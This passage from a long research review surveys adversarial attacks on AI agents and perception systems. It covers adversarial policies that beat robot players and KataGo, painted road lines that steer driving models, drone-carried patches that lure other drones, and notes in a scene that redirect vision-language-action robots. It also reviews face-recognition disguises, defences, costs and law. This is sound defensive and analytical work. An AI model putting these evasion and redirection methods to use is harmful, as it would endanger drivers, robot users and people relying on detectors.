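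$$P_{\text{attacker}}(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b).$$

Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million timesteps, without access to the victim's network. The victims had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion timesteps, so each adversary had less than 3% as much training as its victim.

The trained blocker stays on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without touching it. This blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal one. A blocker that moved at random or not at all won less than 1%, so the runner doesn't fall over whenever it sees something unusual.

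To test whether the blocker won because of what the runner saw, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's observation of the blocker with a fixed, typical starting position and changed nothing else.

| Runner | Games won by normal blocker | Games won by adversarial blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Opponent hidden | 78% | About 1% |

The runner does worse when it can't see a normal blocker, but it wins almost every time when it can't see the adversarial one. The adversary therefore wins because of how its body looks to the runner rather than by blocking its path.

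The method worked less well in a sumo game, where a player loses by falling over. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two other victims the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than normal opponents did. The adversary did even worse when the wrestlers had four legs. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary controlling fewer values in the victim's observation, 15 instead of 24. But a four-legged robot is probably also harder to topple, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

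Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate in the blocking game from 87% to about 10%. A runner that trained only against the adversary could no longer play well against normal opponents. Training against both kinds of opponent mostly avoided this, though the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the improved runners, and these won at least as often as the first one. But they won in a more ordinary way, by tripping the runner, so the extra training may have removed the original weakness.

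### Beating a superhuman Go program

The robots in these games were not especially skilled, which might explain why they were easy to fool. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, plays far better than any human. It learned by reinforcement learning, playing against itself. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo's input shows the whole board correctly, so an opponent can fool it only by leading it into positions that it misjudges.

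Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo. They could query KataGo's network on any position but could not read its parameters. When the adversary looks ahead, it uses that network to predict KataGo's replies, instead of assuming that KataGo plays the same way the adversary does.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search. A simple rule against early passing stopped it completely, so Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary against KataGo with that rule. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large group of stones that closes into a loop, then surrounds the loop and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above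 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

The table shows how the second adversary did against KataGo without the passing rule. Visits measure how much KataGo searches before each move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
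| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helps KataGo, but not enough to be a practical defence. Wang and colleagues estimate that it is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, a move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary plays so badly that human amateurs beat it.

Training this adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, but a person can use its trick without any computation. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a KataGo program on a public server. The expert also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. The trained adversary transferred poorly to two other strong programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, but people have since used the trick by hand to beat both. An attacker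 could therefore find a weakness in an open program and exploit it in a closed one.

### Three attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions that occur during the attack. The adversary then lost all 50 games against a network from May 2023 that used only 32 visits. After further training against the new networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a loop.

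*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others, and trained new adversaries against each.

| Defence | What changed | Adversary's win rate | Defender's visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | More practice games from attack positions | 91% (new "gift" attack) | 512 |
| | | 65% (loop attack) | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Positions from both of these attacks added | 56% | 65,536 |
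| Repeated adversarial training | Nine rounds of new attacks and retraining | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | Different type of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. The other attacks in the table all capture a loop of stones. More search weakens some of them considerably. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports a 27% win rate for the loop attack on the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits.

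In the repeated training, Tseng and colleagues had the defender play 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The final defender usually beat all the earlier adversaries. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, beat it 81% of the time at 512 visits. To a human player, the new loops differ only slightly from the old ones and are no harder to counter.

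At 4,096 visits, however, that adversary won only 4% of games. Defences and search therefore work better together than either does alone, at least against attackers with limited computing power. A robot that has to choose several movements per second has much less time to search than a Go program.

The third defence used a vision transformer to test whether the weakness comes from convolutional networks, which process the board in small neighbourhoods. The transformer compares distant parts of the board directly, but it also lost to the loop attack. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method instead, since a program that only plays itself may rarely encounter such loops.

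*ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers in 720 games from 24 openings that already contained a loop. The adversary succeeded in 23.9% of games against this mixed network, compared with 70.4% against a purely convolutional one. But the adversary had trained against KataGo, and nobody retrained it against the mixed network. The repeated-training experiment shows how misleading such a test can be. Both networks had also learned from human games rather than by self-play, so the result is weak evidence about a mixed network trained the way KataGo was.

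KataGo's creator says in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that added examples have corrected the vast majority of the positions it used to misjudge, but that the underlying problem remains unsolved. Loops can occur in too many combinations with other features of the board to cover them all. The KataGo project has since released transformer networks, according to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. They make fewer mistakes in complicated fights, but given the results with the vision transformer, that alone is no reason to expect them to resist a newly trained adversary.

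### Lines painted on the road

An attacker can also change an agent's surroundings without taking part. In *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, He and Gill (2019) painted black lines on a simulated road. The cars used end-to-end models, which turn camera pictures directly into steering and other controls and have been especially successful when they learn by imitating human drivers.

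Black lines look like skid marks or traces of roadworks, so few drivers would find them confusing or suspicious. The attacker chooses where to put them, how long they are and at what angle. To find a good design, the attacker could simply record whether the car crashes, but most designs cause no crash and would give the search no hint about what to try next. Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, therefore used substitutes such as the total of the steering angles while the lines are in view:

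$$\max_{\delta,\, l} \; \sum_t \theta_t(\delta, l).$$

Here $\delta$ is the pattern, $l$ is its position, and $\theta_t$ is the steering angle in frame $t$. Maximising the total pushes the car right, and minimising it pushes the car left.

The search can't use gradients, because each result comes from a full simulated drive of 20 to 40 seconds. Boloor and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks the design with the largest expected improvement on the best one. If the best score so far is 10, a design certain to score 9 has an expected improvement of zero. A design equally likely to score 4 or 14 also averages 9, but its expected improvement is 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the search tries it next.

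Right turns were the easiest to attack and straight driving was the hardest. With more complex patterns and the better search, Boloor and colleagues found attacks that worked on straight roads too. They also steered cars along chosen paths, for example to the left when the correct route went right. Their analysis suggests that the network partly mistook the lines for the kind of kerb or barrier that usually appeared in left turns.

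These experiments measured how the car drove, which makes them more relevant to safety than tests of a model on single pictures. But they all ran in the CARLA simulator, with cars that relied on one ordinary camera. They don't show whether the same lines would work on a real road, in changing light, or against a car that also uses lidar.

### A patch carried by another drone

A line on the road stops affecting a car once the car has passed it. Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023), in *Flying Adversarial Patches*, proposed mounting a patch on a drone so that it could stay in another drone's view. They tested the idea on recorded pictures. In a follow-up, *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023) used one real drone to lure away another that was supposed to follow a person.

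The victim's neural network estimates where the person is, and a separate controller moves the drone to keep that person in the centre of its view. The attack therefore targets a perception model, not a policy trained by reinforcement learning or imitation. The attackers had full access to the network.

Their drone can carry up to four patches, one on each side of a box, and turns to show a different one. The method optimises the patches together with their size and position in the victim's picture. For each false position $k$ that the network should report, it computes the error $L_{m,k}$ that each patch $m$ leaves, and weights the patches by

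$$w_{m,k} = \frac{e^{-L_{m,k}}}{\sum_j e^{-L_{j,k}}}.$$

If two patches leave errors of 0.2 and 2.0, their weights are 86% and 14%. The optimisation then mainly improves the first patch for this position, so the second can specialise in another position.

During the flight, the attacker's program works out which false position would move the victim closest to where the attacker wants it. It then picks the patch that produces this position and flies it to where the victim will see it at the right size and place. The real flights are better evidence than a simulation that the attack can work physically. But they involved only one pose-estimation network, and an outsider would still have to obtain a copy of it or rely on transfer from another network.

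### Pushes and slippery ground

A walking robot that sees its surroundings correctly can still fall if they behave differently from those it trained in. Xiao and colleagues list twelve attacks on reinforcement-learning agents. Ten alter observations and one alters actions. The twelfth, the only one they class as physical, alters the environment's dynamics, meaning how the world responds to an action. For example, an attacker could shift a robot's weight so that its usual movements make it lose balance. Their attack searches for changes that make the agent fail in a particular way, and the attacker must be able to query the policy but doesn't need to know its parameters.

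The equation for adversarial opponents also covers pushes if $a$ stands for a force on the robot instead of an opponent's movement. If a tester divides each stride into 10 moments and considers 8 directions and 5 strengths, there are 400 possible pushes and 64 million sequences of three pushes. Random trials would cover few of these sequences, and could easily miss one in which the first push makes the robot take a step and the second hits it before its foot lands. A learned attacker can search for such sequences as it would for winning moves in a game.

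Researchers have also used these attacks in training as a defence. Gleave and colleagues cite earlier work that trained reinforcement-learning agents against an adversary that pushed them or changed the friction of the ground. As with the Go defences, an agent that withstands the pushes used in training may still fail against a newly optimised sequence of pushes.

### Robots that follow written instructions

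*When Robots Obey the Patch* attacks vision-language-action models, which act on camera pictures and a written instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf". An attacker who leaves a patch on a table doesn't know which instruction the robot will get, so the patch has to work for many of them. The optimisation can average over instructions as well as camera positions, as EOT does over viewing conditions.

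Shared parts may help attacks transfer between such models. In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a review of research up to May 2025, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri note that autonomous systems widely reuse general-purpose vision models and inherit their weaknesses. An attacker could optimise a patch on a public vision model and hope that the robot uses a similar one. Of the 237 papers in the review, 49 present attacks on vision models in general and only 19 deal with attacks on autonomous systems specifically, so there is much less evidence about whole robots.

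A robot whose model can read may also be open to an attack that needs no optimised pattern. If a note in the scene says "put the cup in the bin", the model sees it through the same camera as the cup, and the robot has to tell its user's instruction apart from text in the scene. If it can't, anyone could redirect it with a handwritten note, and the attack might transfer easily between models because they can read the same words. A test should count how often the robot does what the note says separately from other task failures, since an unfamiliar object on the table could also make it fail.

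### How errors add up and when feedback corrects them

A detector's mistake in one frame doesn't change the next frame, but an agent's mistake does. If a car steers slightly to the left, its next picture shows the road from further left. Let $x_t$ be the car's distance from the centre of its lane, $d$ the extra movement that an attack causes at each step, and $k$ the share of the distance that the policy corrects:

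$$x_{t+1} = (1 - k)\,x_t + d.$$

In the table, the car starts in the centre, and the attack moves it 0.1 metres per step for ten steps and then stops.

| Policy's response | Distance after 10 steps | Distance 5 steps after the attack ends |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects a fifth of the distance ($k = 0.2$) | 0.45 m | 0.15 m |
| Corrects nothing ($k = 0$) | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |
| Steers further away ($k = -0.2$) | 2.6 m | 6.5 m |

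In the first case, the car never gets more than $d/k = 0.5$ metres from the centre, however long the attack lasts. In the third, it keeps drifting even after it has passed the painted lines. The same policy can behave in both ways. A model that has learned only from careful human drivers has seen few pictures taken from the edge of a lane, so it may correct small errors well and respond badly to large ones. An attack then only has to push the car far enough from the centre that the policy's own mistakes keep it drifting. Reinforcement learning gives an agent more experience of its own errors, but attacks still worked on KataGo and the runner that fell over, which were both trained that way.

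Feedback also fails if the attacker controls the signal that the agent uses to correct itself. Suppose a patch makes a drone's network locate the person half a metre to the left of centre, so the drone moves half a metre to the left. If the patch stayed in place, the next picture would look different and the error might shrink. But the attacker's drone carries the patch along with the victim, so the network gives the same output again. After ten such corrections, the victim has flown five metres, although its controller worked as intended at each step.

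An agent cannot recover from some mistakes. KataGo often detects the danger to its stones one move before it loses them, when it is too late to save them. Similarly, a robot arm cannot undo dropping a glass, though it can usually try again after reaching slightly to the wrong side.

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues warn that perception errors can pass into planning and control, and that later stages can amplify them. Later stages can also absorb errors, as the trackers did in the stop-sign simulations by Wang, Luo and colleagues. End-to-end models have no separate tracker to do this, so whether they recover depends on what the policy has learned to do from the position the attack has put it in.

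## How far should security operators rely on a detector that someone wants to fool?

Researchers disagree about how much these attacks should worry the people who run cameras. Some argue that a weakness an attacker can trigger at will is much worse than an ordinary error rate. If a detector misses 2% of people at random, an intruder has a 2% chance of getting past, but that figure doesn't apply to an intruder wearing a pattern that makes the detector fail. Others argue that attackers rarely bother with such patterns because easier methods work at least as well.

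Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued for the second view. They imagined someone who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction. Designing stickers that make the cars misread the stop sign takes expertise, and the stickers may not work on the cars' software. Knocking the sign over works every time, in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a car has to cope with missing ones anyway. Similarly, at a guarded entrance, patterned glasses would fool only the camera, but a good prosthetic disguise would fool the guard as well.

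They mainly criticised research on defences against changes too small to notice, because they could not find a real system whose attacker would need the change to be invisible. That criticism doesn't apply to adversarial clothes, which are conspicuous, but the comparison with simpler methods does.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, studied what attackers do in practice. According to the slides of a 2023 talk by Apruzzese and colleagues, they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They also examined about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that a security company's detector could not confidently classify. Most were unlike the pages the detector was trained on, and a sample of the others used tricks known for decades.

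Both searches would tend to miss the most successful attacks. A page that fools the detector completely is confidently labeled harmless, so it never appears among the uncertain cases. An incident database contains only failures that somebody noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove the claim in their title.

### When robustness is worth its cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turned the disagreement into a comparison of costs in 2025. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy it loses when its makers train it to resist attacks, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model fails on attacks only as often as on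 other inputs. Leaving out the cost of training, the two models are equally good when

$$c_a \, p \, (A - z) = c_n \, (1 - p) \, z.$$

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this simplifies to $z = pA$. With an accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model is worth using only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. If a successful attack is a hundred times as harmful as an ordinary error, almost the same loss is acceptable when only one input in 10,000 is an attack. So the answer depends heavily on what the detector protects. The assumption about robust models is optimistic, since adversarial clothes hid people from an adversarially trained detector in 65% of frames.

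Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies don't need robust models yet. They make exceptions for governments, banks and suppliers whose models other companies build on. They also warn that once a company has fixed its other weaknesses, adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest way in. One of their cases is antivirus software, which anyone could install at home and study until they found a way around it. Similarly, an attacker can buy an off-the-shelf security camera and try out clothes in front of it.

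### RAND's test of military detectors

RAND, a US research organisation, studied whether such attacks would be practical in war. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues imagined US forces using cameras, imaging radar and intercepted voice messages to look for a valuable asset that the enemy is trying to hide. Software analyses all three sources, and people check what it finds.

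Keeping the model secret gave little protection in one test of a small image classifier, although the attacker could alter every pixel digitally. The classifier was 73% accurate on normal pictures. Faint changes computed with full knowledge of the model cut its accuracy to 8%. An attacker who knew neither its design nor its training data, and had to build a substitute model, still cut its accuracy to 18%.

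Physical attacks were much harder than digital ones. The researchers, who had full access to all three detectors, put printed patches on a Jeep, drove it through desert and woodland, and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 120 metres. Patches added digitally had reduced detection to nearly zero, but the printed ones disrupted it only when the drone was low. Above about 30 metres, the camera could not resolve the pattern. Surveillance aircraft film from much further away, and the researchers estimate that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field, which is too large for a moving vehicle. Even a patch that hid the vehicle in 99% of frames would let the detector find it about once every 3.3 seconds, if the frames were independent.

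Simple methods did better against the other sensors, at least at first. In a simulation, small metal reflectors placed on vehicles lowered the radar detector's mean average precision from 57% to 32%. Retraining the detector on pictures with reflectors brought it back to 56%. For voices, the researchers compared computed noise with cruder changes to the recording. The software normally identified 82% of speakers. This fell to 70% with computed noise, 56% with static, and 32% when the sampling rate was lowered by 10%, a change listeners could not hear. The comparison was unfair because the computed noise was designed to fool software that transcribes speech, not software that identifies speakers.

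Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. That conclusion is well supported for cameras high above a moving vehicle but weaker for a camera at a gate, because later patches by Cheng and colleagues hid people in most pictures taken from within about 40 metres. Their RAND study also left out decoys, which could produce more false detections than people can check.

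The researchers recommend combining several sensors, but warn that a simple majority vote isn't enough. They cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Nobody was trying to fool the car's software, but it changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

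### Goggles, snoods and printed faces

Disguises that need no computing are also an alternative to optimised patterns. Six product designers gave Petrelli and colleagues 120 ideas for avoiding face recognition, and the researchers tested 50 on themselves. All the disguises that worked hid the eyes and the bridge of the nose, and masks over the mouth and chin failed.

They then made seven disguises and asked 14 people to walk past cameras in three places. At an access gate, with the camera at face height, both recognition programs identified everyone whose face was uncovered. A high camera in a hall and uneven lighting in a corridor made both programs much less accurate, even when faces were uncovered.

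A larger test at the gate involved 39 people. In each trial, a person walked once and the program chose the identity it found in the most frames. The table shows how many of the 22 white participants the program identified correctly. The snoods were tubes of thin printed fabric pulled over the face, and the hat had lights under its brim. For the first two columns, the researchers picked the program that performed best against each disguise, which an operator could not do. The last two columns show results for a single program from 2024, first with only the participants in its database and then with about 3,000 other people added.

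| Disguise | Best program, 2023 | Best program, 2024 | One program, 39 people | Same program, 3,000 people added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Safety goggles | 40% | 68% | 50% | 24% |
| Snood with lines | 18% | 76% | 62% | 20% |
| Snood with blobs | 33% | 90% | 71% | 30% |
| Lit hat | 55% | 45% | 32% | 24% |

Newer software identified far more people in snoods, but much of that gain disappeared when the database was larger. Police watchlists can contain 10,000 people, so the last column is probably the best guide to real use. Dusty safety goggles, which a maintenance worker might wear, defeated the program about three times out of four.

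The test didn't include optimised patterns, so it can't show which approach works better. An optimised pattern may have an advantage because it can leave the face visible. A guard would probably be quicker to stop someone with a snood over their eyes than someone in odd glasses.

A T-shirt with a photograph of a face on it is another simple attack. In *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts* (2022), three standard programs detected the printed face more than 99% of the time on average. The test pictures showed eight people and 100 shirts. According to Biometric Update's *T-Shirts have become a facial recognition threat*, the system is likely to match the printed face if the wearer hides their own with a mask or their hands. The article adds that border authorities already consider such shirts a potential risk, partly because a jacket can hide the printed face until the wearer reaches the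 camera.

*Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) proposes a simple check for faces printed on T-shirts. One program draws a box around each face and another draws a box around each person. A real face is near the top of the person's box, so the system reports an attack if the face box starts much lower. Biometric Update reports that the check made no mistakes on the test pictures, including 152 genuine ones.

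The check assumes that the picture contains only one person. An adult standing behind a child could set it off, because the child's face is well below the top of the adult's bounding box. The check therefore suits a gate better than a crowd. It also requires the person detector to find the wearer, and a shirt that combines a printed face with an adversarial pattern might prevent that.

### Incidents and demonstrations

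MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A MITRE fact sheet cites losses of over $77 million from an "adversarial attack" on a foreign tax authority's face recognition system. This was a real crime, but it bypassed the camera and needed no printed pattern or other physical change to the scene. According to Raff and colleagues, fraudsters in China used stolen photographs to make videos of the victims' faces. PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, a copy of the ATLAS record, reports that the fraudsters fed the video to the system through a virtual camera app.

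ATLAS also lists a physical attack on a commercial face identification service. But PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* labels it an exercise, carried out by MITRE's own security testers. The wrapped Toyota and Simon Weckert's shirt were also demonstrations.

Raff and colleagues reviewed eight well-known "real-world" cases, mostly from ATLAS, and the tax fraud was the only one in which somebody stole money. So criminals have profited from attacking face recognition, but none of these records describes a criminal using an optimised pattern against a camera. This is reasonable evidence that such crimes have been rare, but weaker evidence that they have never happened, because a burglar the camera missed leaves no record of an attack.

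### What a miss costs, and who notices

How far an operator can rely on a detector depends on what happens after it misses someone.

| System | Result of a miss | Chance to correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Door that opens for known faces | The door stays shut | Immediate, because the person asks for help |
| Watchlist at an entrance | A banned person gets in | A guard may notice a disguise |
| Perimeter alarm | No alarm sounds | Only if another sensor or a patrol notices |
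| Searchable camera archive | The search leaves out a recording | As long as the recording exists |
| Weapons targeting | A target escapes or attacks first | Other sensors may find it, if there is time |

At the door, the dangerous error is a false match, which lets in an impostor. Errors are easiest to correct in the archive, because an investigator can watch the recording or search it again with newer software. They are hardest to correct in the perimeter alarm if the camera is its only sensor. In weapons targeting, both missed and false detections can kill people. An operator who lowers the confidence threshold to catch camouflaged vehicles will also get more false detections, some of which may be of civilians.

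Human review works well against false detections. In RAND's scenario, people check each reported target before anyone acts on it. But these reviewers see only what the software reports, so they can't correct a miss. A guard who watches the entrance directly can correct one, because the guard can notice someone with a covered face without an alert.

Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of the model's outputs. This can reveal misses, but the sample must be large if misses are rare. Suppose one recording in 10,000 shows an intruder whom the detector missed. Someone who checks 300 random recordings a day will find such a case on only about 3% of days. If none of the 300 contains a miss, the operator can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of all recordings do. It would be more efficient to check recordings in which a motion sensor responded but the detector found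 nobody.

It is important to find the first miss because the fix can then be quick. The RAND researchers estimate that a software update takes hours and retraining staff takes weeks, while the time needed to notice an attack depends largely on luck and on how often people make spot checks. Operators should therefore not rely on a camera's detector as the only safeguard where a miss would go unnoticed and could not be undone.

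### Standards and law

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is non-binding guidance. It lists three main ways to reduce the risk of adversarial examples: adversarial training, adding random noise to inputs, and formal verification, which proves properties of a model mathematically. It also warns that these methods reduce accuracy or require more computing time.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure, and where appropriate to include measures against adversarial examples. This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed it (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). It now starts on 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, such as identifying people remotely by their faces, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.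 The Act excludes military systems, and its list of high-risk biometric uses leaves out systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as a gate that compares a traveller with a passport photograph.

US state laws restrict what drivers may do to their number plates. California bans altering a plate to avoid electronic capture by the police, and bans selling products meant to obscure plates. Since October 2025, it has been a crime in Florida to put material on or around a plate that interferes with recording it. That wording seems to cover both the clear sticker that Benn Jordan demonstrated and the patterned frame that Max Harari designed. These laws don't directly address patterned clothes.

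### The arguments over evasion

The privacy case begins with a point made by Petrelli and colleagues, that people in public places can't stop a camera from recording their faces and may not know that it is identifying them. Police have also used face recognition at demonstrations, and false matches have led to wrongful accusations. In a British police trial in 2018, only 8 of the system's 42 matches were correct.

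The technology has since improved. In a 2022 test in London, it identified 89% of the people it was meant to find, with an estimated false-positive rate of 0.017% for a watchlist of 10,000 people. But if 100,000 people walk past and five are wanted, the police can expect four or five correct alerts and 17 false ones. Innocent people therefore have a reason to avoid the system, even if it is accurate by most standards.

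The public-safety argument against allowing these disguises is that they also work for a burglar, a stalker or someone banned from a school. A city can't allow a pattern only for protesters, and publishing a working pattern makes it available to everyone. Drivers who hide their plates can also avoid responsibility for hitting someone. The argument is strongest for plates, which exist to identify vehicles, and weaker for clothes, because people may generally walk down a street without identifying themselves.

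Evasion can also harm bystanders. In the tests by Petrelli and colleagues, the programs often gave a disguised person somebody else's name instead of reporting an unknown face. They mistook white participants for one particular man 55 times when their faces were uncovered and about 950 times when they were disguised. There were ten disguised walks for each undisguised one, so the rate per walk rose by about 70%. If the police had relied on these matches, some people who avoided recognition would have drawn suspicion onto him.
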